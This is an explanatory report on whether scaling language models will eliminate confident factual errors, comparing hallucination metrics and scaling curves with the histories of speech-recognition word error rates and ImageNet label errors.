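# Will scaling eliminate confident factual errors? Evidence from past error rates, theory and current models

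## What counts as a confident factual error, and how an error curve is read

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They sometimes make false statements about the world that often read exactly like true ones. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations. For several years developers have improved language models largely by scaling them, which means making them larger and training them on more data with more computation. Many kinds of mistake have become rarer as they have done so. People disagree about whether confident falsehoods will disappear in the same way, and the answer depends first on which errors are counted.

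Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to get better at predicting an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the sentences in that text as true or false. In post-training, developers shape how the model responds to people, including whether it ever says "I don't know". Scaling mostly concerns pretraining. Changes to post-training are separate from scaling, even when a new product includes both.

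According to OpenAI, greater scale almost completely removes errors in spelling and matching parentheses, because both follow consistent patterns. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from a text that mentions it. Larger models hold more such facts. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results on a set of hard factual questions for two open OpenAI models, one with roughly six times the parameters of the other. The larger model answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, while the smaller answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% incorrectly.

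### Errors, slips, abstentions and hedges

A confident factual error is a false statement of fact presented as true, with no sign of doubt. It must be specific enough to check. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) requires a wrong name, date, number, place or similar detail, and warns graders against penalising an answer merely for containing something the reference answer lacks.

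Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's post. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The same paper also includes a reasoning error. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the question contains everything needed for the right answer. The model handles text in multi-letter chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K), which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step, spelled the word out and got 1. But step-by-step reasoning cannot recover a birthday that never appeared in the training text. The survey *Loki's Dance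 of Illusions* (2025) also separates logical fallacies from factual hallucinations. It has another class for faithfulness errors, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes as failures involving the supplied context or instructions, such as a summary that contradicts its document.

The line between lacking a fact and failing to recall it is less clear than these labels suggest. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) rewords each question several ways without adding hints. If the model answers every version wrongly and never abstains, the paper calls this a confabulation. If it fails on the original wording but succeeds on at least one variant, the paper calls this a semantic illusion. In the second case, the model seems to contain the fact but fails to produce it when asked the original question. Most tests use only one wording per question, so they can't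 distinguish the two, although scaling might affect them differently.

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, says the model does not know, or asks for clarification. Graders can easily mistake clarification requests for wrong answers. For *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two people score answers from five open models. The two agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time, but both marked many clarification requests as wrong, and the team had to relabel 247 replies as abstentions.

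A guess can also be hedged. If a model has little to go on when asked for a date, "September 30" is a bluff, "sometime in autumn" admits the limits of what it has, and "I think it was September 30" falls somewhere between. Standard tests often ignore the difference. SimpleQA, the question set used for the comparison below, counts a wrong answer as wrong even with a hedge attached. Most mistakes are not hedged, at least in the sample that Sadi and colleagues collected, where 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". That figure includes some milder qualifiers, because the raters put words like "likely" and "generally" in the same class as plain declarative sentences. Only about 2% of wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely". Hedging was also a poor warning sign, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong and so were 40% of unhedged ones. On this evidence,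 a published error rate overstates the rate of strictly confident errors by a third or more. This correction is rough because the sample covers only open models answering 142 questions, half the time with a key detail deliberately removed. Where nobody has coded the wording of answers, the rate of wrong answers has to be used in place of the rate of confident errors.

### Several error rates from one set of answers

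Suppose a model faces *n* questions, gets *c* right and *i* wrong, and abstains on *a*. Accuracy is *c/n*, the overall error rate is *i/n*, and the abstention rate is *a/n*. These three add up to 100%. The conditional hallucination rate, *i/(i + a)*, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or abstained on. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, with partially correct answers added to the denominator. Sadi and colleagues report selective risk, *i/(c + i)*, the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

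Results on SimpleQA show how far apart these numbers can be. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. This makes the set hard by design, so an error rate on it does not estimate the error rate in ordinary conversation. OpenAI published results for two of its models, which answered from memory without web search. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

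| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Overall error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | 52% | 1% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |

On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, o4-mini places slightly ahead of the newer model, but it gives almost three times as many false answers. It almost never abstains, while the newer model abstains on about half the questions.

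One might suspect that the newer model simply has a better grasp of which facts it holds. A rerun suggests that instructions matter at least as much. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put the SimpleQA questions to GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again. With no special instructions GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and silent on the rest, against 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong for o4-mini. Then they told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so that guessing cost nothing. GPT-5-mini's errors jumped to 76.7% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, which put it level with o4-mini on errors and a little ahead on accuracy. One sentence in the prompt had moved the error rate by 56 points, with no change in the model's size or in what it had learned. Any comparison of error rates across generations of models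 has to reckon with this, because developers change scale and answering habits together. (Why ordinary training pushes models towards guessing is a separate argument, taken up later.)

"Hallucination rate" has more than one definition. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* lists a rate of 75% for o4-mini on SimpleQA, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions. The formula of Jackson and colleagues gives a rate close to 100% for the same answers. Both usages are valid, but a reader who compares a figure from one with a figure from the other will see a trend that does not exist.

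The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25, while a scaled-up successor answers 80 correctly, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 5. The overall error rate falls from 25% to 15%, but the conditional hallucination rate rises from 50% to 75%, because the successor gave a wrong answer to 15 of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly. The overall rate is more useful for estimating how many falsehoods reach users, and the conditional rate for judging whether the model detects gaps in its knowledge.

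### Reading the curve

Forecasts of what scale will do usually rest on a simple formula:

error = E + A/N^a

N is the scale, measured for instance in computation. E is the error floor, the level the curve approaches but does not go below. A sets the size of the part of the error that scale can remove, and the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks as N grows. If E is zero, the formula is a pure power law, and each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by the same factor.

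Researchers mostly fit this formula to *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses this form, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use a version with separate terms for model size and data. Factual error rates are a different measure and may not fall as smoothly. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Applying the curve to factual errors is therefore an assumption, though a convenient one for showing what is at stake.

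An error rate of 10% that halves with each tenfold increase in scale falls to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%. If 2 of the original 10 points are a floor and only the other 8 halve, the rate falls to 6%, then 4%, then 3%. The table adds a third curve, which has no floor but a gentler slope (an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.3).

| Scale | No floor, error halves | 2% floor, excess halves | No floor, slower decline |
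|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 6% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

A floor is hard to detect because the slope isn't known beforehand and has to be estimated from the same few data points. The first two curves are already a full percentage point apart after one step, but that comparison assumes a known slope. If the slope can vary, the curve with the 2% floor must be distinguished from the one in the last column, and over the first three rows those two never differ by more than about a third of a percentage point. At an error rate of 6%, a test would need more than 20,000 questions for a gap that small to equal two standard errors, and SimpleQA has 4,326. Yet at a million times the starting scale, the curve with the floor has an error rate more than three times that of the other, which is still heading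 for zero.

Fits to real models show the same trade-off between floor and slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the loss of six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. On logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line and a power law with a floor bends, but over a short range the bend is slight, and people have often drawn a straight line anyway.

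Uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with every further tenfold step, and having to estimate the floor widens it more, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explains. The early points on the curve, which come from small models, also depend on how many training configurations are tried. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried 4 configurations at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Some curves also don't have the usual shape. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes some that start flat before they decline, and others that fall, rise and fall again. A flat stretch in such a curve would look like a floor without being one.

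### What a plateau can mean

When an error rate stops falling, the most obvious explanation is that it has reached a real floor. Some questions have no answer that a model could determine, and others depend on facts missing from its training data. More scaling of the same kind will not help with these questions, and a model that answers them anyway will keep getting them wrong.

Mistakes in the answer key produce the same flat line. Wei and colleagues checked the SimpleQA key by having a third person, who had not worked on the questions, answer 1,000 of them. The automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong. Of these, 15 were correct answers that the grader had misjudged, 13 were the person's own mistakes, and 28 came from faults in the questions or the key, such as reputable sources that disagree about a date. Wei and colleagues put the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%, so a model that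 never erred would still appear to be wrong that often. This is more than the whole floor in the worked example. Automatic matching can add to this error, because the list of accepted answers may omit a valid one.

A test becomes saturated when the best systems all score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models and judged 29 of them saturated. They based this on whether the gap between the first and fifth models exceeds what chance would produce, and whether scores are near the highest level observed. They use the term "stagnation" when the top models bunch together well below the ceiling, which later models may change. Results on a saturated test are weak evidence about errors on harder questions, because a model can be nearly perfect on common trivia and very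 poor on obscure case law.

The last possible reason for a flat curve is that researchers stopped working on the problem. A chart of best published results only changes when somebody publishes a better one, so once results seem good enough or a more fashionable problem turns up, the line stays at whatever level researchers had reached. Historical error curves are especially prone to this because the people who drew them had little reason to keep testing an old task. Researchers can check for this by trying the task again with current methods. They can check a suspect answer key by re-examining the items that the best systems "fail", and a saturated test by using harder questions.

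### Three meanings of "eliminate"

A program can avoid every factual error by never answering. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful program that answers questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This report therefore asks how far the overall error rate will fall if developers keep enlarging models and their training data, without changing how they train them to answer, and the models still answer at least as many questions correctly.

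"Eliminate" may mean an error rate of zero. On the curve above, the error rate approaches zero with scale only if E is zero, and even then it never reaches zero. OpenAI holds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are avoidable, because models can abstain. These claims are compatible, but scale alone may or may not lead models to abstain.

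A more modest target is a rate below that of careful people. SimpleQA gives a rough figure of 1.3%, based on the third person's 13 slips in 1,000. Seven of those were incomplete answers, such as a year without the month, and only six contradicted the source the person had cited. In the worked example, the curve that halves with no floor falls below 1.3% at a thousand times the starting scale, while the curve with a 2% floor never does. The comparison favors people, however, because this person had sources at hand and the models answer from memory.

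"Eliminate" may also mean reducing the error rate until it is too low to matter in use, but no single threshold suits every use. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, inventing the expansion of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. Scoring rules can reflect this difference. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. None of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 reached 90% accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted. The number of questions matters too. A service that answers a million factual questions a day with an error rate of 0.1% gives a thousand false answers daily, and whether that is tolerable depends on what people do with them.

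## Speech recognition: word error rates since the 1990s

Researchers have published error rates for speech recognition for about thirty years, many of them on the same kind of telephone call. These rates give a real curve to compare with the hypothetical ones above. They fell steeply, flattened in the mid-2000s, fell again and then flattened near what looked like a lower limit.

The usual measure is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a human-made reference transcript and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), meaning wrong, missing and extra words. It divides their sum by N, the number of words in the reference:

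word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "and it was in the garage" and the system outputs "it was and the old garage", the opening "and" is missing, "in" has become "and", and "old" has been added. That makes three errors for six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%.

A missing word counts as much as a wrong one in the word error rate, so guessing usually gives a better score than leaving a gap, much as it does on accuracy leaderboards for language models. But speech recognition is easier in another respect, because the recording usually contains the information needed to identify the word, while a language model asked for someone's birthday may never have had that date in its training data.

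### Two sets of telephone calls

Most of the figures come from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls that Texas Instruments recorded in 1990 and 1991 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) describes about 2,400 calls among 543 speakers, totalling roughly 260 hours. An automated operator connected two people, never the same pair twice, gave them a topic and recorded each side separately.

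In 2000 the US standards agency NIST ran an evaluation whose recordings became the standard test. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Speech* (2002) lists 20 unreleased Switchboard calls and 20 from CallHome, a collection of unscripted calls between friends and relatives. Each half has about 21,000 words, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about 21 words. Rates below are for the Switchboard half unless noted otherwise.

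### From 43% to 4.3%

Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) trace the early years in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*. A strong recogniser had a word error rate of 43% on Switchboard in 1995. In autumn 1997, six research groups had rates of 35% to 43% on a later Switchboard collection and 54% to 58% on CallHome, according to results that ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, compiled. Cambridge University reached 19.3% on the Switchboard half of a 2000 test. Its rate over both halves was 25.4% in NIST's official results (2000), which implies about 31% on the CallHome half. IBM then won a 2004 government evaluation with 15.2%.

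The decline then stalled at an error rate of around 15% in the mid-2000s, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). Recognisers of that period had an acoustic model, which matched sounds to parts of words, and a language model, which estimated how likely a sequence of words was. The acoustic model used Gaussian mixtures, a fairly simple statistical description of each sound.

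In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the mixtures with a deep neural network and cut the error rate on a different set of telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. Several groups soon reached 12–14% on Switchboard with systems much simpler than IBM's from 2004.

IBM reached 8.0% in 2015 by training on nearly 2,000 hours of speech, merging two kinds of network, and rescoring the output with better language models. *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) reports 6.6%. Microsoft reached 5.8% later that year (*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, 2016). Neural language models cut the error rate of one of its recognisers from 8.6% to 6.6%, and combining several recognisers lowered the rate to 5.8%. *English Conversational Telephone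 Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports 5.5%, and Xiong and colleagues reached 5.1% through small improvements in every component.

The last two records came from IBM recognisers that map sound directly to text with a single network. Tüske, Saon and colleagues (2020) reported a word error rate of 4.7% in *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model*. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) combined four such networks and reached 4.3%.

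| Year | Team | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | not reported |
| 2020 | IBM | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% |

Between 1995 and 2004 the error rate fell by about 11% a year, though the set of recordings changed over that period. It fell by about 20% a year between 2015 and 2017, and by about 4% a year between 2017 and 2021. Anyone fitting a curve to the mid-2000s alone would probably have found a floor near 15%, but the next change of method brought the error rate below that.

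Not all of this improvement came from scale. The 5.1% and 4.3% systems learned from about the same 2,000 hours of speech as the 8.0% system. By 2021 IBM reached 5.0% with only 300 hours, slightly better than Microsoft's 2017 record. In 2015, the IBM team had thought human accuracy was reachable within a decade, most likely with several orders of magnitude more training data and more sophisticated networks.

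More data did help when the method stayed the same. When Microsoft increased one network's training data from 300 hours to 2,000, the error rate fell from 7.7% to 6.6% on Switchboard and from 17.0% to 12.5% on CallHome. Nearly seven times as much data removed about a seventh of the errors on the easier calls and a quarter on the harder ones. Hestness and colleagues measured this kind of relation more systematically. The historical curve combines the effects of scale and new methods, and most of its later decline came from new methods, so it can't be used to forecast what scale alone will do.

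### How many errors people make

For years researchers cited a human error rate of 4%. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* traces the number to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. The Microsoft team therefore added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm, without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each segment and a second corrected it. The corrected transcripts had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's recogniser had 5.8% and 11.0%, so the team announced human parity.

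IBM doubted the figures and commissioned its own measurement from Appen, another transcription firm. Three selected transcribers worked independently, and a fourth checked all their work. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) gives the total number of listening passes as 12 to 18. The best transcriber had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. By this standard, neither company had matched human accuracy on either set, and Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

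Microsoft adopted the stricter 5.1% as its target and announced in August 2017 that it had reached that rate. On CallHome, speech recognition systems did not match the error rate of careful human transcribers until 2021.

Both figures depend on how the humans were tested. IBM picked its best transcriber by their score on the test itself, which makes human performance look better, and Stolcke and Droppo admit that Microsoft adjusted the formatting of its human transcripts in the transcribers' favour. They also point out that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would probably do better. On a related test, earlier researchers had found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1–4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. The "human level" error rate can therefore vary by several percentage points depending on how much effort the transcribers put in.

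The total error rate also combines omitted words with wrong or extra ones, a distinction that matters more for confident errors. On CallHome, where Microsoft claimed parity with human transcribers, the transcribers left out 6.5% of the words and the machine 3.3%. But the machine had about 65% more wrong or extra words, at 7.9% against 4.8%. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* suggests that people may avoid writing down what they are unsure of, although pressure to work quickly would have the same effect.

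In other ways, human and machine errors were similar. Stolcke and Droppo found that speakers who were hard for the machine were usually hard for people too (a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome), and that both mostly made mistakes on short words such as "I", "and" and "it". Conference visitors who tried to tell a human transcript from a machine one succeeded in 53% of 353 attempts, not significantly better than chance. Stolcke and Droppo attribute the correlation to properties of the speech. Errors in the reference transcript would also produce some of it, because they would add to both error counts in the same places.

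### How much of the plateau was in the answer key

There were reasons to doubt the reference transcripts used to score recognisers. According to OpenSLR, a repository of speech data, the first transcripts of the Switchboard collection had error rates above 10%, and a team at Mississippi State University released a new version in the late 1990s. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a finding that 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcribers were judgment calls about contractions, stumbles, and fast or unclear speech. A reference transcript contains only one version of each disputed passage, and a recogniser that outputs a different version is marked wrong.

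In 2021 Tüske and colleagues described their system's 4.3% word error rate as practically the limit of the Switchboard benchmark. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) scored the same output at 2.3%.

They had hired a professional linguist to check the reference transcript against the audio. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but none from a machine. Most of the corrections reversed changes made by one script, which had expanded every contraction in the reference ("I'm" to "I am"), whatever the speaker had said. The linguist restored the spoken form and chose the contraction where the audio was ambiguous.

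Faria and colleagues then changed the scoring rules one at a time. The table shows the results for IBM's record-setting system and Microsoft's commercial service after each change.

| Scoring, each step added to the last | IBM research system | Microsoft service |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference and rules | 4.63% | 8.62% |
| Newer official lists of equivalent spellings | 4.39% | 7.95% |
| Corrected reference transcripts | 2.72% | 6.08% |
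| Either form of a contraction can match | 2.63% | 5.79% |
| Hesitations such as "um" removed from the output | 2.45% | 5.30% |
| "Uh-huh" and similar sounds optional, then removed | 2.37% | 4.54% |
| Whole call scored as one segment | 2.30% | 4.50% |

Correcting the transcripts lowered IBM's error rate by 1.67 percentage points, or about 360 words, more than 70% of the total reduction. The later steps are more debatable. Dropping "um" and "uh-huh" from the output removes errors without showing that the recogniser heard those sounds correctly. Faria and colleagues dropped them because Google's service never writes "uh-huh" and the official rules penalised it for that design choice. If those sounds count as real words, the figure to use is 2.63%, the rate before they were dropped.

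Roughly half of the apparent error at the plateau therefore came from the reference and the scoring rules. From 2017 to 2021 the published rate fell from 5.1% to 4.3%, a cut of 16%. If about 2 points of both figures were artefacts, the real fall was from 3.1% to 2.3%, a cut of 26%. This calculation is only illustrative, because Faria and colleagues did not rescore the 2017 system and the correction varied between recognisers. But a constant error in the reference makes real progress look slower and slower as a system improves, as also happened in image classification. The remaining 2.3% may contain a true floor, but one rescored research system is not enough to estimate it.

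The rescoring also affects whether IBM's system can be said to match humans. Under the new rules, two paid human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice IBM's. The words IBM's system produced were now also slightly more likely to be correct (98.1%, against 97.3–97.5% for the services). But IBM's system had received the calls already cut into utterances, which the services hadn't, and cutting them in advance lowered Google's error rate by 1.3 points. The services also didn't listen to the calls a dozen or more times, as Appen's team had.

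The paper reports an *oracle* word error rate of 0.18%, which no recogniser achieved. Faria and colleagues took a baseline recogniser whose best guesses had an error rate of 5.9%, added 28 words missing from its vocabulary, and had it list up to 10,000 alternatives for each phrase. A scoring program then used the correct transcript to pick the closest alternative. The right words were almost always somewhere on the list. Very long lists will include some right answers by luck, but half of the phrases had 14 alternatives or fewer. Most of the baseline's remaining errors were therefore failures to choose the right candidate, a little like a language model answering a question correctly only when someone rewords it. Such a list is useful as it stands for searching recordings, but producing a single transcript still requires choosing among the alternatives.

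Errors in the training data limited accuracy less than errors in the test key. Transcribers had produced most of Microsoft's training transcripts under the quick guidelines, which give 9.6% disagreement, yet the recogniser reached an error rate of 5.8%. Scattered mistakes presumably largely cancel out over thousands of hours, but systematic ones may not. The recogniser often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh", a mistake people rarely made, and the Microsoft team suspected that the training transcripts had treated the two inconsistently. This confusion accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of the error rate.

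### Harder recordings

Researchers kept working on CallHome, whose calls are harder to transcribe than Switchboard's, and the results suggest that this difficulty delayed progress without stopping it. The error rate fell from 14.1% in 2015 to 6.8% in 2021, about the same as Switchboard's five years earlier. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026), which still uses both collections, attributes CallHome's difficulty to interruptions, changes of topic and frequent murmurs of acknowledgement. IBM's 2015 system also had only 15 hours of CallHome speech among its nearly 2,000 hours of training data.

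In 2017, Saon and colleagues offered another explanation for the gap between the two halves: 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked this using the four speakers who don't. The machine's error rate was higher for those four, 7.5% against 5.9%. But human transcribers, who hadn't trained on any of the speakers, also did worse on them, 7.7% against 6.0%. The four seem to be harder to understand, though they are too few to settle the question.

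Researchers have since moved to more varied tests, such as the Open ASR Leaderboard, which *Position* (2026) describes as a response to the saturation of tests on short English clips. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare 86 systems on recordings that include audiobooks, meetings and earnings calls. As of 27 March 2026, the lowest average error rate was 5.42% on English clips of up to about 30 seconds and 7.32% on longer recordings. The researchers can't rule out that some systems were trained on the test recordings, in which case the true rates would be higher.

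A single product's error rate can vary widely with the material. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 averaged 2.67% on speech in five other European languages, nearly all of it read aloud, 5.83% on the short English clips and 7.32% on the long English recordings. Model size made less difference. IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 had an error rate of 6.00% on the short clips with 2 billion parameters and 5.76% with 8 billion, while the later version 4.0 reached 5.52% with 1 billion.

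Accuracy on accented speech is harder to assess from these averages. When Microsoft announced its 5.1% error rate in 2017, it listed accented speech, noisy rooms and distant microphones among the unsolved problems. The leaderboard's long recordings include CORAAL, a large set of interviews with African American speakers, but the published average combines them with earnings calls and TED talks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect.

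Distant microphones still cause many errors, especially when several people talk at once. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) report in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* that machines match or beat people on several tests with one speaker close to the microphone. On AMI, a collection of office meetings from 2005, the lowest error rates were still above about 20% when the system also had to work out who was speaking. In a 2024 challenge with four to eight people around one recording device, the best systems had an error rate of about 11%. That is higher than the error rate of IBM's telephone system of 2015, although the AMI and challenge figures also penalise words assigned to the wrong speaker, so they aren't strictly comparable with Switchboard's.

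The history of speech recognition gives little support to the idea that error rates settle at a fixed floor. A new method brought error rates below the 15% plateau, and about half of the measured error at the plateau near 4% came from the reference transcripts and the scoring. A low error rate on one kind of recording is also weak evidence of a low rate on another. Similarly, language models that do well on common trivia may not do as well on other questions.

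The importance of the remaining errors depends on how people use the transcript. Cornell and colleagues had language models summarise the meetings from transcripts that varied widely in quality. Some transcripts with error rates above 50% produced summaries roughly as good as those based on the best systems' transcripts, because the language models could work around the mistakes.

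## Image classification and word tagging: errors in the answer key

On Switchboard, about half of the last measured error came from the reference transcripts and the scoring rules. In image classification, several teams have checked the answer key image by image, so there is better evidence on how many of the counted errors were not real mistakes and on what errors remain when those are removed.

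The standard test comes from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, 410 of them organisms such as dog breeds. Researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images, each with a single label. A classifier must choose a category for every image.

There are three common ways to score a model's guesses. One photograph shows an ox, a barn and a fence, but its only label is "ox". Top-1 accuracy counts the model as right only if its first guess is "ox". Top-5 accuracy counts it as right if any of its five best guesses is "ox". Multi-label accuracy uses a key that lists every valid category, so "barn" is also a correct first guess.

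The winners of the yearly ImageNet challenge cut the top-5 error rate from about 28% in 2010 to about 16% in 2012, when a deep neural network won, and to just over 2% in 2017, the contest's last year. Top-1 accuracy took longer to rise. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports 76.0% for ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, and 91.0% for CoCa, the best model tested. Four years later, the best of the ten models compared in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) scored 91.3%. These figures suggest that the top-1 error rate stalled near 9%.

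### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten popular test sets for wrong labels (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). They first used a program to flag items for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label. It flagged 5,440 items in ImageNet. Five paid crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item and chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. The team counted the given label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

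By this rule, 2,916 ImageNet labels (5.8%) were wrong. For 1,428 of these, most workers preferred the model's suggestion, and for 597, most saw both the labeled object and the suggested one in the picture. The error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten test sets, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the items the program hadn't flagged.

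Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related categories, drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice immediately, and looked up difficult species online. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that 33.3% of all images had several valid labels. One image labelled "pier" actually showed a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", showed an almost identical snake, the sidewinder, which the team could confirm only by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

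The annotators could see suggestions from models and needed this help. On hard images where GPT-4o had disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time.

Even so, the correct labels are not settled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new labels with a relabelling from 2020 and found that the two agreed for only 86% of images on whether the original label was right. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new labels and 15.7% according to the 2020 relabelling.

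### What better labels did to the scores

The new labels raised some models' scores far more than others. The table gives top-1 accuracy for five of the ten models, excluding images with no valid category. A prediction counts as correct under the new key if it matches any valid label.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
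| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP2-g | matches images to text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | supervised classifier | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
| EVA-02 | supervised classifier | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, gained 5 to 6 points. Supervised classifiers, which learn from ImageNet's own training labels, gained at most 1.2 points.

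The original and new labels conflict on 4,150 of the 48,114 images compared, so a classifier that never made a mistake could score at most 91.4% against the original labels. EVA-02 scored almost exactly that, even though it was wrong on 8.6% of images under the new labels. According to the counts that Volkov and colleagues published, it gave a valid answer on about a third of the disputed images. It must have given the same wrong label as the original key on at least another third, because its score against the original labels would otherwise have been lower. It may have learned the original annotators' habits from the training labels, or it may confuse the same species they did.

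In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues similarly found that larger networks matched the wrong labels on mislabelled images more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. A model with enough capacity can therefore learn the answer key's mistakes, and its published error rate is then lower than its true error rate.

### The mistakes that were left

Vasudevan and colleagues started from the models' errors instead of the labels. They tested ViT-3B, an image model with 3 billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, on 20,000 images that already had a multi-label key. It made 676 apparent mistakes. Five of the researchers reviewed all of them, using image searches and a written guide to the categories. In one case they accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and finding that the same model of car was used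 as a taxi there.

In 298 of the 676 cases, the model's answer was right or debatable, or the original label was faulty. The paper's title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the model classified as "bagel". Removing these 298 cases left 378 mistakes and raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

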